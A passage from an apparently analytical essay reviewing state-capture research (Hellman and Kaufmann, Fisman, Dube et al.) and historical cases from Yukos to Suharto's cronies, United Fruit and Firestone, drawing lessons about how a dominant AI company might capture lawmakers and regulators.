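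The ranking does not follow regime type neatly. Azerbaijan, an autocracy, and Latvia, a new democracy, both had high capture scores. Belarus and Uzbekistan scored as low as the best democracies, probably because their private firms were too small and their rulers too strong for much capture to occur. Most high-capture states fell between these autocracies and the best democracies. They had privatised a great deal and held elections, but they had built few of the institutions that make markets work, and a few people still held most of the power. Half-reformed countries had both firms rich enough to buy laws and officials free to sell them.

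According to Hellman and Kaufmann, captor firms in high-capture states grew more than twice as fast as other firms, while the enterprise sector as a whole grew at somewhat less than half the rate in low-capture states. The raw averages in the earlier paper differ a little. Over three years, captors' sales in the high-capture group grew by 31 percent and other firms' by 8 percent. Average growth for all firms in that group was 11 percent, against 21 percent in the low-capture group. In low-capture states such as Hungary, captors grew more slowly than their competitors, so a bribe that could be a good investment in Ukraine could be a waste of money there.

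Sales growth might also have caused the bribery, if officials singled out successful firms and extorted money from them. Hellman and colleagues checked this by using each firm's founding year and how insecure its property had been three years earlier to predict whether it was a captor, and the estimates hardly changed. The check assumes that a firm's age affects growth only through capture and the other factors in the equation, which is doubtful for young companies. The captors' extra sales did not bring extra investment, which suggests they were collecting rents and doing little to expand the economy.

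Captors in high-capture states were also more than five times as likely as other firms to report that their property had become more secure, although the average firm's property was less secure there than in low-capture states. Captors had privately bought from officials the protection that courts should give everyone, so they depended on those officials and had a reason to leave the courts weak.

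Civil liberties seem to have limited capture. Among countries that had reformed at a similar pace, capture was much lower where people could speak, publish and organise freely. However, a comparison of 22 countries cannot show whether free speech restrained the captors or survived because they were weak. Hellman and Kaufmann recommend competition in the economy and politics, so that no firm can monopolise access to those who make the rules.

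### What managers could and could not report

Interviews can show whether managers believe rivals are buying laws, and whether those who admit to paying have done well, but not which laws anyone bought or how much those laws harmed the public. A manager who has lost a contract may wrongly blame corruption, and one who lives under a dictator may say nothing.

Hellman and colleagues checked whether managers in some countries tended to answer too negatively or too positively. They compared complaints about telephones with the number of lines per person, and complaints about the exchange rate with its actual movements. The answers matched the facts reasonably well, with some doubt about Armenia. But managers risk nothing by complaining about telephones, so the test is little evidence that they answered honestly about the sale of decrees.

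A more serious limitation for studying a dominant firm is that the sample was weighted towards small and medium-sized businesses, and its large firms were more often state-owned than private. Hellman and colleagues concede that it contained only a few companies of the kind an oligarch would own, and they describe the captors they found as embryonic oligarchs. The survey is therefore good evidence of how ambitious newcomers behaved, but it missed most of the people who had bought the largest favours.

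*Laws for Sale* uses laws and regulations rather than self-reports to measure capture in Russia's regions from 1992 to 2000, recording which firms received preferential treatment. Politically powerful firms again did better than others. In heavily captured regions, firms without connections did worse, small businesses grew less and the state lost some of its ability to tax. But the paper found no evidence that capture slowed a region's overall growth. Both kinds of data show private gains from capture, while only the comparison between countries shows damage to the whole economy, and those countries also differed in many other ways.

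### How Russia's magnates won the state and lost it

In 1995 the Russian government was short of money and President Boris Yeltsin faced an election the following June. The banker Vladimir Potanin proposed that private banks lend the state money and hold its shares in large companies as security. Parliament was hostile to privatisation, but Yeltsin approved the scheme, known as loans-for-shares, by decree. The bankers therefore had to persuade only the president and a few ministers.

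Banks that organised the auctions often won them. Potanin's bank ran the sale of 38 percent of Norilsk Nickel, a giant metals producer, rejected a rival bid about twice as high as its own, and won with an offer barely above the $170 million minimum. Mikhail Khodorkovsky's bank handled the bidding for Yukos, an oil company, and a firm linked to the bank took a 45 percent stake for $159 million. The state could recover the shares by repaying the loans, but it never did. From the autumn of 1996 the lenders could sell the shares, and they mostly sold them to their own companies.

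The timing gave the bankers a reason to support Yeltsin, because they would not own the shares outright until after the election and his Communist opponent might have cancelled the deal. Early in 1996 Yeltsin's support was below 10 percent. Leading businessmen paid for much of his campaign, and the main television channels, in which Boris Berezovsky and Vladimir Gusinsky had large interests, campaigned for him. Yeltsin won the second round in July with about 54 percent of the vote. It is uncertain how much the businessmen's help decided the result, since he also spent public money freely and many Russians feared a return to communism. Potanin became first deputy prime minister the next month, and Berezovsky soon joined the Security Council.

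What followed fits Hellman's model well. In 1997, ministers sold a quarter of the telephone company Svyazinvest to the highest bidder, in one of the first honest auctions. Potanin's group won. Berezovsky and Gusinsky, who had done well from rigged privatisation and had supported the losing side, used their television channels and newspapers to attack the ministers who had run the sale. The quarrel also split the magnates.

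When Putin met the leading magnates in July 2000, by most accounts he offered them an unwritten bargain that the state would not reopen the privatisations if they kept out of politics. Putin alone could decide whether a magnate had kept the bargain. Gusinsky had already spent three days in jail, and the state-controlled gas company Gazprom took over his television channel in 2001. Berezovsky went into exile.

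By 2003 Khodorkovsky's oil company, Yukos, produced about a fifth of Russia's oil. He tested the terms by financing opposition parties, lobbying parliament against higher oil taxes, and challenging Putin on television about corruption in the state oil industry. He was also negotiating to sell a large stake in Yukos to an American oil company. Armed agents arrested him at a Siberian airport in October 2003. The tax authorities then billed Yukos more than $20 billion and auctioned its main production unit to an unknown company, which the state oil firm Rosneft bought within days. A court declared Yukos bankrupt in 2006. Khodorkovsky stayed in prison until Putin pardoned him in December 2013. An arbitration tribunal in The Hague awarded the former majority shareholders about $50 billion in 2014, but Russia refused to pay.

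### What let the state turn the tables

The magnates had profited from a presidency that could give away an oil company by decree, and the next president used the same powers against them. On a measure of presidential power that Slantchev reproduces, Russia scores 9 in 1992 and 15 from 1994, after Yeltsin had defeated parliament and introduced a new constitution. The concentration of power that had made the state easy to capture also left parliament and the courts unable to protect a captor who had fallen out of favour.

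In 1995 the state needed the bankers' loans and Yeltsin needed their television channels. The financial crash of 1998 ruined several of the banks, and oil prices then rose. By 2003 the government had a budget surplus, a popular president and control of national television. In terms of selectorate theory, the ruler could now replace the magnates as supporters.

Russia's magnates had little legal protection. Hellman and Schankerman report that nearly three-quarters of Russian firms in the 1999 survey doubted that the legal system would uphold their property and contract rights. The magnates had done little to strengthen the courts and had instead bought protection from individual officials, who were later replaced. Because so much of their property came from rigged sales, prosecutors could build a case against almost any of them, and few voters would object.

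Yukos was also easy to take over. Its oil fields could not be moved, most of the workers stayed in their jobs, and the state already owned the export pipelines and an oil company that could run the fields. An AI developer might be harder to keep running after a seizure.

One case can't establish which of these conditions mattered most. Ukraine had the same capture score as Russia in 1999, and its magnates kept financing rival parties and television channels for many years. No Ukrainian president held enough power for long enough to subdue them all, which suggests that control of the presidency was decisive in Russia. But Ukraine also lacked Russia's oil revenue, so its presidents needed rich backers more.

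Putin did not need to destroy every magnate, because after what had happened to Yukos, the others could see what would happen to them if they disobeyed. Potanin kept his share of Norilsk Nickel, and Roman Abramovich sold the oil company Sibneft to Gazprom in 2005 for about $13 billion. The Russian case suggests that a firm's arrangement with a president who faces few checks may last only until that president leaves or no longer needs the firm.

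### When the basic rules are still unwritten

Hellman and Kaufmann attribute the region's vulnerability to timing. These states were distributing property while rewriting the basic rules of their economies and politics, so a single favour could bring in rents for many years. Governments are now in a similar position with AI, as they decide who pays when a system causes harm, who may inspect a model, and what a developer must prove before releasing one. A dominant firm would gain more from shaping those first laws than from winning exemptions later.

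The partial-reform argument also implies that such a firm would want a half-finished AI law, which would keep rivals out and leave the firm itself almost unsupervised. Like the large drug companies in Peltzman's example, it might accept costly licensing and then resist the rest of the programme, such as independent audits, liability for damage, or rules that let a ministry move its data to another supplier. The warning sign would be a company that supported the first AI statute and then lobbied against every measure needed to complete it.

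The comparison is weaker on the source of the firm's advantage. The magnates' rents came from state property and from price gaps that further reform would have closed. An AI developer's lead may come from its models, staff and computing power, and would survive even a complete and well-designed set of rules. Capture would be only one source of that lead, so finishing the legislation would solve less of the problem than it did in Poland or Estonia.

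Most established democracies have courts, auditors and tax offices much older than the AI industry, so a firm that obtained a favourable AI law there would still face judges it had no part in choosing. In the post-communist countries of the 1990s, the judges, the property laws and often the constitution were new as well, and a captor could influence all of them at once. Weak states that are only now building such institutions resemble those countries more closely than established democracies do.

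The post-communist transition could also be completed. The Baltic states, Slovenia and Slovakia built competitive markets and joined the European Union in 2004, and the prospect of membership gave their politicians a reason to complete the reforms. AI systems change so quickly that lawmakers may have to rewrite the rules every few years, with no comparable reward for getting them right. Each rewrite would give a dominant firm a chance to capture the rules and its opponents a chance to reverse that capture.

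Hellman's remedy was to give the losers a say, because they had the strongest reason to resist the winners. That worked best where people knew they were losing. Polish pensioners in the 1990s could see that rising prices had eroded their savings. But someone whose benefit claim fails because of a faulty AI system may never find out that AI was involved, especially if the law bars outsiders from inspecting the system.

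## Business cronies under Suharto and Marcos

Favoured businessmen in Southeast Asia had much longer to enjoy their gains than Russia's magnates, who had only a few years before a new president could take them away. Suharto ruled Indonesia from 1966 to 1998, and Ferdinand Marcos led the Philippines from 1965 to 1986, ruling as a dictator from 1972. Critics called the businessmen around them cronies because they owed their privileges to a personal tie with the ruler. Some cronies shaped the rules of whole industries, and one had more say over Indonesia's forests than the forestry minister. But their power came from the ruler, who could give it to someone else, and most of their privileges ended soon after he fell.

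### Suharto's licences and monopolies

The largest crony business was the Salim group. Its founder, Liem Sioe Liong, arrived from China in 1938 as a poor migrant, supplied the army and got to know Suharto, then an officer. Dieleman and Sachs (2008), in *Coevolution of Institutions and Corporations in Emerging Economies*, reconstructed the group's history from 56 interviews, company reports and thousands of press articles. Suharto's government offered cheap loans, exclusive import licences, tax breaks and protection from foreign competition to businessmen who would make goods Indonesia had been importing. Liem had the connections to get these favours and, unlike many other cronies, the ability to run the factories.

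Only the state trading agency Bulog could import wheat, and Salim's company Bogasari had special rights to mill it. *Political Trade Protection in Developing Countries* (Mobarak and Purbasari 2005) cites newspaper reports that Bulog sold Bogasari the wheat for well below the world price. Control of the country's flour then helped Salim take over the market for instant noodles. The government also sometimes amended regulations that got in the group's way. It did so when Salim wanted to list a cement company that did not meet the stock exchange's criteria, and again in 1995, when a limit on companies with a large market share would have stopped Salim from making more noodles.

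Timber concessions were another reward. According to CIFOR, an international forestry research centre, the forestry department awarded 519 of them between 1967 and 1980, covering 53 million hectares, without competitive bidding. An officer or official often took a 20 to 25 percent share for securing and protecting the concession, while a foreign or ethnic Chinese partner supplied the money and did the logging. The government later banned log exports to encourage plywood production, and Suharto's friend Mohamad "Bob" Hasan came to control the plywood trade through Apkindo, the producers' association. According to an article reposted by the Asia Pacific Solidarity Network (2002), Apkindo controlled export licences, so a mill that disobeyed its orders risked losing its foreign customers. The campaign group Down to Earth called Hasan the de facto forestry minister and the real minister powerless.

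Suharto's children received similar favours. In 1992 the trade ministry gave a clove monopoly to his youngest son, Hutomo, despite fierce opposition from clove cigarette makers. Hutomo's "national car" later received tax, customs and credit privileges. A company in the business group of another son, Bambang, held import licences for 12 commodities used in milk production. Some competitors had licences for three or four, and others had none.

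Mobarak and Purbasari explain why a corrupt ruler would prefer licences to tariffs. A tariff is public, and it protects every producer in an industry, including the crony's rivals. A licence protects one firm from both domestic and foreign competitors, and the paperwork was only a signed form, usually two pages long. A ruler could similarly favour an AI firm by requiring a security permit for every advanced model and then approving only one supplier.

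### What Suharto's health was worth

Raymond Fisman's *Estimating the Value of Political Connections* (2001) uses share prices to estimate what such favours were worth under Suharto. If a firm's value depended on him, its shares should fall when investors heard that he was ill. Profits are a poor measure because a firm may spend much of what it gains on keeping the ruler happy.

Fisman used a Jakarta consultancy's ratings of the 25 largest business groups, which ran from one (least dependent on political connections) to five (most dependent). The groups belonging to Liem, Hasan and Suharto's children all scored five. The 25 groups had 79 companies listed on the Jakarta exchange. Fisman searched news reports from 1995 to 1997 and found six episodes of rumours about Suharto's health. In all six, the more dependent firms did worse.

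The gap was wider when the rumour was more serious. Fisman measured seriousness by how far the whole Jakarta market fell, after allowing for movements elsewhere in the region. Pooling the six episodes gave him this relationship:

extra fall for each step up the index = 0.19 + 0.28 × market fall

For each percentage point the market fell, the shares of a firm one step higher on the index fell a further 0.28 percentage points. The 0.28 figure is statistically significant, but the 0.19 figure could easily be due to chance.

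Rumours only made Suharto's departure more likely, so the market's reaction to them doesn't show the full value of a connection to him. To estimate that value, Fisman asked investment bankers in Jakarta how far the market would drop if Suharto died suddenly. The most common answer was 20 percent. Putting 20 into the equation gives 0.19 + 5.6, or about 5.8 percentage points for each step in dependence. The most dependent firms are four steps above the least dependent, so the gap between them is about 23 points.

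Fisman warns that this inference is "quite far out of sample". The equation implies that even the worst of the six rumours lowered the market by only about 3 percent, so the estimate depends on the same linear relationship holding for a fall about seven times as large. It also relies on the bankers' guess. The figure would be too low, however, if investors expected some connections to keep their value under the next president.

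Two checks support the basic finding. Dependent firms did no worse than others in the week after the government floated the currency in August 1997, or after sharp falls on the American market, so they were not simply more sensitive to bad news. Fisman found no systematic relationship between dependence and share prices around Suharto's resignation in May 1998, which should have been the best test. Riots, a collapsing currency and an international rescue were moving prices at the same time, few shares were changing hands, and the new president, B. J. Habibie, was Suharto's longtime associate.

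The rumours are still good evidence of how long investors expected a bargain with one man to last. Investors did not count on Indonesia's ruling party, army or large bureaucracy to keep Suharto's promises after he had gone, though any of them might have done so.

### Who got the import licences

Mobarak and Purbasari extended Fisman's method to unlisted companies. They found that shares in 29 of 285 listed firms fell unusually far on days when a newspaper reported bad news about Suharto's health. They then traced those firms' directors to other businesses and identified 237 connected firms among more than 22,000 manufacturers. Only 1.5 percent of all the manufacturers held an import licence, but connected firms were 6 to 22 percentage points more likely to hold one, depending on the method and the firms compared.

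This test could be circular, since a firm's shares might fall on news of Suharto's illness because it had an import licence to lose. Mobarak and Purbasari therefore repeated it counting only companies that belonged to Suharto's blood relatives, because having a licence could not have created those family ties. These companies were still 4.8 percentage points more likely to have a licence. However, the licence records date from 2000, two years after Suharto resigned, so they may miss some of the privileges he granted.

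The licences seem to have damaged competition. Between 1990 and 1997, the combined market share of the four largest firms rose by 11 percentage points in industries with licences and by 3 points in the others. In the licensed industries, the most productive firms also became less likely to have the largest market shares. Unlike the survey of post-communist managers, this study covers one country under one ruler, so differences between national institutions can't explain the result.

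### Who gave the orders in Jakarta

An insider told Dieleman and Sachs that Liem and Suharto met every week. Another interviewee described a large project that the local government and several cabinet members opposed. The businessman behind it asked the Salim family to take it to Suharto, who approved it. In this case a firm prevailed over ministers by persuading the president.

The government also made requests of Liem. In the 1980s it wanted a steel industry and "encouraged" him to pay 40 percent of the cost of a plant. In return it gave his Salim Group a temporary monopoly on steel imports, and it bailed the group out when the business lost money in the early 1990s. Liem and his son Anthony called the plant a "special task" from the government and admitted that it was not the most rational investment. In another case, Liem spent $200 million rescuing a bank partly owned by a foundation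 linked to Suharto.

Suharto seems to have chosen his business partners partly for their political weakness. Liem belonged to the ethnic Chinese minority, which many Indonesians resented and which had no chance of becoming a political force, so Suharto could let him grow very rich without creating a rival. A dictator who chose an AI supplier the same way would look for a company whose owners could never hope to govern, such as foreigners or members of an unpopular minority.

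The Salim family saw the danger of depending on Suharto. Anthony Salim told Dieleman and Sachs that the group had invested abroad since 1975 and tried from 1979 to rely less on the government. By the mid-1990s about a third of its business was outside Indonesia, but the favours at home were too profitable to give up. Liem never openly defied Suharto, so nobody can say for certain what would have happened if he had.

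### Marcos and the old families

Unlike Suharto, Marcos came to power in a country whose richest families had long held land, companies and seats in Congress, and had treated the government as a source of loans and licences. In *Oligarchs and Cronies in the Philippine State* (1991), the political scientist Paul Hutchcroft calls such a state patrimonial, meaning that officials run it as a personal affair. In his account, whichever families held office decided who received the state's privileges, and the bureaucracy was too weak to stop them. His later book *Booty Capitalism* traces the same plunder through the banking system.

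The Lopez family had done particularly well. It owned the broadcaster ABS-CBN, a newspaper, and Meralco, which supplied Manila's electricity. The historian Alfred McCoy, whom Hutchcroft cites, found that every Lopez investment had depended on state regulation and licensing, and that the family funded political campaigns in return for favours. Fernando Lopez was Marcos's vice president, but the family and Marcos fell out in 1971.

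Until 1972 a family that lost an election could wait for the next one, because rivals still controlled parts of Congress, the courts and local government. Marcos declared martial law that September and took control of all three. Soldiers closed the Lopez family's newspaper and its broadcaster, ABS-CBN. In November the government arrested Eugenio Lopez Jr., who ran ABS-CBN, and accused him of plotting to kill Marcos. His father, hoping to get him released, signed over the family's controlling interest in Meralco to a foundation run by the brother of Marcos's wife, Imelda, for a down payment of about $1,500. Marcos still did not release the son, who escaped from prison in 1977. Meralco kept supplying Manila with electricity, so Marcos lost nothing by changing its owner.

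Hutchcroft argues that under martial law Marcos only singled out enemies, while his friends and relatives plundered the state as the old families had done. He disagrees with some scholars who have described martial law as the state turning against part of the elite. Marcos himself presented it as an attack on the oligarchs. The cronies' position was also precarious. Ricardo Silverio, who had built up a large car business, later fell from favour, and Hutchcroft mentions speculation that the reason was a romance between Silverio's son and Marcos's daughter.

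Eduardo Cojuangco received control over a tax, one of the largest privileges. From 1973 the government collected a levy from coconut farmers each time they sold their crop. In 1975 it used the money to buy a bank, where it deposited later collections without interest. Cojuangco ran the bank and received shares in it. The bank financed a company that bought up most of the country's coconut oil mills, so the farmers had paid for a near-monopoly that could hold down the price of their crop. A decree declared the levy money the farmers' private property, which kept government auditors from examining it.

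Sugar planters had a similar problem with Roberto Benedicto, who had been at law school with Marcos. Benedicto headed the Philippine Sugar Commission, whose trading company was the only legal buyer of export sugar and could therefore pay planters well below the world price and keep the difference. Both men used the state's power to coerce, and Benedicto had a public office as well as private businesses. This makes it hard to say whether firms had captured the state or Marcos had handed parts of it to his friends. The second seems more accurate, because Marcos could also take those parts back.

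### What the cronies kept

Outsiders ended many of Suharto's favours before he fell. The Asian financial crisis of 1997 forced him to borrow from the International Monetary Fund, and in January 1998 the IMF (1998) announced that Indonesia would abolish the clove marketing board and dissolve the plywood, cement and paper cartels. The government also cancelled the national car's special privileges in its *Memorandum of Economic and Financial Policies* (1998). No Indonesian court or parliament had been able to do any of this. But Suharto soon lost faith in the programme, perhaps because it hurt people so close to him, as Soesastro, Aswicahyono and Narjoko report. In March he made Hasan minister of trade and industry. Two months later, mass protests forced Suharto to resign.

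The collapse of Suharto's rule showed how much his cronies had depended on him. As it collapsed, rioters set fire to Liem's house, and depositors rushed to withdraw their money from his bank. The new government rescued the bank and demanded about $5 billion from Liem's family. Hasan lost his cabinet post and eventually went to prison for corruption.

Yet many of them remained rich. At least one new minister wanted to dissolve the Salim group, but others thought the economy couldn't do without it. It had a near-monopoly on noodles, a staple food, and on the flour needed to make them. The government allowed the family to repay its debt by handing over companies. According to an official of the debt agency, these were valued at 70 percent more than the government later got for them. Being indispensable helped Salim survive and get good terms, but it did not let the group decide who governed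 or regain its old privileges.

Over the longer term, too, firms connected to Suharto lost only part of their position. *Does Democratization Promote Competition?*, a World Bank study by Hallward-Driemeier, Kochanova and Rijkers (2020), compared factories before and after Suharto's fall, leaving out the crisis years. Under Suharto, his family's firms had a market share 2.8 percentage points higher than that of comparable firms. After his fall, this advantage shrank by 1.8 points, or by 1.2 when the study followed the same firms over time. Competition improved only modestly in the industries where the family had been strong. The wider group of connected firms produced 15.8 percent of manufacturing output just before the crisis and 13.4 percent in 2000.

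In the Philippines, a popular uprising backed by part of the army drove Marcos into exile in February 1986. The new president, Corazon Aquino, set up a commission to recover the money that Marcos and his friends had taken. Hutchcroft reports that by late 1989 the commission had recovered only a tiny part of it, most prosecutions had failed, and critics were accusing the commission of misusing seized assets. The Lopez family got its broadcaster back and regained a stake in Meralco.

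Cojuangco fled with Marcos but returned in 1989, came third in the 1992 presidential election and later resumed the chairmanship of San Miguel, the country's largest food and drinks company. He and the coconut fund had bought large blocks of its shares in 1983. The Supreme Court let Cojuangco keep one block, and in 2012 it awarded the block bought with the levy to the state, for the benefit of coconut farmers. A new president could cancel within months the privileges that Marcos had granted him by decree, but the courts took 26 years to settle who owned the shares. A firm that expects its patron to fall therefore has good reason to turn its favours into ownership quickly.

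Researchers disagree about how much changed in 1986. Hutchcroft thinks families continued to plunder a weak bureaucracy under every kind of government. Quimpo blames particular regimes, arguing that predatory rule ended with Marcos and returned under Presidents Joseph Estrada and Gloria Arroyo. If Hutchcroft is right, removing a dictator under an AI firm's influence would merely let other firms compete for the same officials, but it could do much more good if Quimpo is right.

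### When a crony might get the upper hand

For most of Suharto's and Marcos's time in power, replacing a crony was easier than replacing the ruler. This fits selectorate theory, which predicts that supporters who would have no place under the next leader will stay loyal in return for little. A firm could gain leverage if the ruler were dying, or if it had something that neither he nor his successor could get elsewhere.

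Marcos had serious kidney disease by the early 1980s, and the people around him began to prepare for his death. His defence minister, Juan Ponce Enrile, had chaired the board of the coconut bank and profited from the same system as Cojuangco. But Enrile also had followers in the army, and in 1986 he led the revolt that brought Marcos down. Cojuangco's position rested on money and Marcos's trust, and he left on the same night as Marcos. A ruler's illness seems to give an opening to allies who have something a successor needs. A firm that ran the army's communications or the secret police's surveillance might be in Enrile's position, especially if it could choose which faction to serve.

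None of the cronies had technology that only they could operate. Other managers could run a power company, a flour mill or a plywood cartel, and the ruler could usually find one among his relatives. A ruler would find it much harder to hand a relative an AI firm whose systems stopped working without its own engineers.

Outsiders could use Fisman's method to recognise such a firm. If an AI company receives monopolies and large contracts from a dictator, but its shares hardly move when he is rushed to hospital, investors are betting that the next ruler will need the company just as much. Salim's shareholders never had that confidence, even though the group supplied food to much of the country.

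## Foreign companies in weak states: United Fruit and Firestone

Suharto and Marcos could replace most of their cronies because each had a bureaucracy, an army and other managers to turn to. The rulers of Honduras, Guatemala and Liberia in the early twentieth century had far less to draw on. They collected little tax outside their capitals and struggled to build railways or pay their foreign debts. Foreign companies offered to supply what was missing in return for a concession, a contract that gives a company long-term rights over land, resources or infrastructure, often with tax and legal privileges. United Fruit, an American company that grew and shipped bananas, came to control Guatemala's railways and main ports. Firestone, an American tyre maker, lent money to the Liberian government and gained a veto over its future borrowing. How long each company could keep this power depended partly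 on how much the US government helped it.

### Railways and presidents in Honduras

Honduras wanted a railway from the Caribbean coast to its capital, Tegucigalpa, but already owed more than $120 million, mostly to British lenders. According to Country Studies, a Library of Congress history, from 1913 Honduras gave United Fruit's railway subsidiaries land for every kilometre of track they laid. The government expected a national network, but the companies ran the track through land suited to bananas and never reached the capital. They soon held most of the best land on the Caribbean coast, and in towns such as Tela and La Ceiba they often had more authority than local officials.

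Fruit companies also helped decide who was president. In 1910 President Miguel Dávila gave the Vaccaro brothers, who traded bananas, a rail concession that banned rival lines within 20 kilometres. This angered Samuel Zemurray of the Cuyamel Fruit Company, who had already helped finance an invasion against Dávila in 1908. Dávila was also negotiating a treaty under which New York bankers would refinance the national debt and run the railway, while American officials collected the customs duties. Zemurray imported his equipment duty-free and could expect the American officials to end this exemption.

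Zemurray hired a mercenary, Lee Christmas, to overthrow the government with a few hundred armed men, and chose a former president, Manuel Bonilla, to lead the next one, according to *The ousting of the president of Honduras, 1911*. The Honduran congress rejected the treaty by 33 votes to 5 while Bonilla's invasion was under way. Dávila resigned after American mediation, Bonilla won the next election, and Zemurray got his land and tax privileges. Zemurray had defeated the policy of both the Honduran and American governments, even though the American Secret Service had been watching the plotters in New Orleans.

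Competition between foreign companies weakened the Honduran state. Selectorate theory suggests that a ruler gains when suppliers compete, because each can then demand less, but this depends on the government being able to turn one down safely. In Honduras each company could finance its own faction, and the losing company could pay for a rebellion. Rumours of company backing accompanied one revolt after another. In 1917 Cuyamel, supported by the Honduran government, extended its track into territory that Guatemala also claimed. Guatemala, supported by United Fruit, sent troops, and the two countries nearly went to war before the United States mediated. The companies' rivalry ended in 1929, when United Fruit bought Cuyamel.

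### The contracts in Guatemala

In Guatemala, United Fruit dealt mainly with dictators who ruled for many years. Hernández's *Bananas, Ports, and Railroads* traces the contracts they signed. In 1904 Manuel Estrada Cabrera contracted Minor Keith, one of the company's founders, to build the last stretch of railway to Guatemala City. In return, Keith received the existing state-owned line to the Atlantic port of Puerto Barrios and large tracts of land beside the track, and the government gave up its right to regulate wages and working conditions. A 1924 contract leased the company land along the Motagua River for $6,000 a year plus one cent for each stem of bananas it exported.

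United Fruit got more land on Guatemala's Pacific coast in 1930 by promising to build a port there. The port would have let other planters avoid the company's railway. In 1936 the dictator Jorge Ubico released the company from its promise and let it grow bananas on the land anyway. His government received $50,000 and a loan of $1 million.

In the worked example of selectorate theory, a firm could decide who governed by supplying half the ruler's budget. United Fruit supplied almost none of Guatemala's budget, but the country depended on the company far more than its tax payments suggested. In 1928 its taxes made up 0.4 percent of government income, while coffee brought in 13 percent. Much of that coffee, though, had to travel on the company's railway, and by 1930 the company also owned the wharves at Puerto Barrios. It could also put competitors at a severe disadvantage, since independent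 banana growers paid freight rates up to ten times its own.

Historians disagree about how much choice the dictators had. Kenneth Grieb argues that Ubico had to give way in 1936, because coffee prices had collapsed, no other company would invest, and United Fruit was threatening to move elsewhere. Paul Dosal thinks both dictators could have found other investors. He points out that a leaf disease was then destroying the company's Atlantic plantations, so Guatemala should have had the stronger bargaining position. In his account, the company won because it had to persuade only one man. Estrada Cabrera's opponents later found a letter in which Keith offered him 500 shares, though Dosal found no conclusive evidence of bribery in 1936.

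Dosal also argues that an independent legislature would have stopped the monopoly. The vote in Honduras partly supports this, but Liberia's legislature later approved Firestone's terms in votes held within days of each other. A legislature protects a country from a bad contract only if its members have some reason to refuse it and the government can manage without the money.

Despite its privileges, United Fruit could not keep Ubico in office, and it did not intervene when students, teachers and young officers overthrew him in 1944.

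### Land reform and the coup of 1954

The next threat came from the land reform of Jacobo Arbenz, an elected president. His Decree 900 of 1952 allowed the government to take uncultivated land from large estates and give it to peasants. United Fruit was especially exposed because it kept large reserves of unused land in case disease ruined its plantations. Time reported that the government took 233,973 acres at Tiquisate and offered $594,572 in 25-year bonds, while the company valued the land at $15,854,849, nearly 27 times as much. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2004), the government based its offer on the low values the company itself had declared to avoid tax.

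When the company could not stop Arbenz within Guatemala, it sought help from the American government. Its publicists, including Edward Bernays, promoted newspaper stories about a communist threat, and in 1954 the American government formally demanded that Guatemala pay the full claim. In June, Carlos Castillo Armas invaded from Honduras with several hundred men, and the CIA supported him with planes and radio propaganda. The Guatemalan army could easily have beaten him but mostly declined to fight, partly because its officers feared a larger American intervention. Arbenz resigned on 27 June, and Castillo Armas returned the company's land.

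The journalists Stephen Schlesinger and Stephen Kinzer argue in *Bitter Fruit* (1982) that the Eisenhower administration would probably have ignored Guatemala if United Fruit had not exaggerated the danger. The company also had ties to the administration through Secretary of State John Foster Dulles, who had been a senior partner in a law firm that worked for it, and his brother Allen, the director of the CIA. Both brothers owned United Fruit stock.

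Most later historians who used the archives disagree. Stephen Streeter, who reviewed their work in History Cooperative, concludes that it is untenable to claim United Fruit masterminded the coup. Richard Immerman found that American officials had mistaken a nationalist for a communist. Piero Gleijeses found that Arbenz sympathised with the communists, although Moscow did not control them, and that Washington worried more about the land reform winning the communists peasant support than about bananas. Nicholas Cullather's history for the CIA reports that the agency, not the company, persuaded the State Department to pay attention to Guatemala. The agency also rejected one possible leader of the invasion because he was United Fruit's lawyer. José Manuel Fortuny, a former leader of the Guatemalan communists, had reason to blame the company, but said "They would have overthrown us even if we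 had grown no bananas."

The two motives are hard to separate because both were reasons for the same policy. According to a U.S. State Department record of a meeting before the coup, American official John Cabot told Guatemala's representative that a dispute over a highway was "subsidiary" to communist infiltration. At the same meeting, Cabot handed over a note about the expropriation of United Fruit's land.

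Immediately after the coup, the administration let the Justice Department go ahead with a long-delayed antitrust suit against United Fruit. The suit weakened the company's monopoly and contributed to its eventual break-up. The government got its way against the company's wishes, so United Fruit had not captured Washington, though its publicists may well have influenced how Americans saw Arbenz. The company had benefited from a decision that the US government was free to make or withhold.

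### Share prices and secret decisions

Share prices offer another kind of evidence of how close companies were to such decisions. Fisman's study of Suharto used public rumours, whereas Dube, Kaplan and Naidu (2011), in *Coups, Corporations, and Classified Information*, studied decisions that were meant to be secret. They used declassified documents to date 22 decisions to approve, fund or cancel operations against governments in Iran, Guatemala, Congo, Cuba and Chile. All five governments had taken or threatened the property of listed foreign companies. If the decisions stayed secret, the companies' share prices should not have reacted until the coup.

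Dube and colleagues found that share prices rose after secret authorisations. They measured each company's exposure as the value of its expropriated property divided by its market value, and adjusted for movements in the wider market. They estimated that a fully exposed company would have gained 9.4 percent in the four days from an authorisation and 13.4 percent in 16 days. For Guatemala the four-day figure was 16.5 percent. United Fruit's exposure there was only 14.8 percent, so the estimate implies that its own shares rose by about 2.4 percent (0.148 × 16.5).

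With only 22 events, the researchers also checked whether luck could explain the result. Returns were above the median for an earlier, quieter period after 18 of the 22 events, which would happen by chance less than once in 250 times. Shares of similar companies with no stake in the coups did not respond. The effect disappeared when the researchers moved the dates backwards or forwards by 5 to 40 days. There was also no effect for Cuba, perhaps because newspapers had already exposed the planned invasion, or because traders expected it to fail.

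In Guatemala, United Fruit's shares fell during the coup because the officers who first replaced Arbenz did not support giving the land back. The shares rose sharply when the new government took over. A fully exposed company would have gained 77 percent from the coup authorisations and the change of government combined, with about two-thirds of that gain coming before the coup. This implies a gain of roughly 10 percent for United Fruit, which was less exposed.

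Somebody who knew the secrets was evidently trading on them or passing them to people who did. The study can't identify the traders or show that company profits motivated the officials. The shares had not been falling before the authorisations, so the CIA does not seem to have been responding to new losses at these companies. Dube and colleagues document personal links close enough for secrets to be passed on. John Cabot's brother Thomas, for example, had at different times run United Fruit and held a senior post in the State Department.

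### Firestone's loan to Liberia

Liberia never had a colonial ruler, but by the 1920s it was close to bankruptcy, and France and Britain had been taking pieces of its territory. Descendants of Black American settlers, a small minority of the population, ran the government. Harvey Firestone wanted rubber that did not come from British colonies. In 1926 he obtained the right to lease up to a million acres of his choice for 99 years and an exemption from nearly all present and future taxes. Liberia Past and Present's *President Charles King* puts the million acres at 4 percent of the country and nearly 10 percent of its arable land. The rent was 6 cents an acre a year (Pearson 2025, *Executive Order No. 151*).

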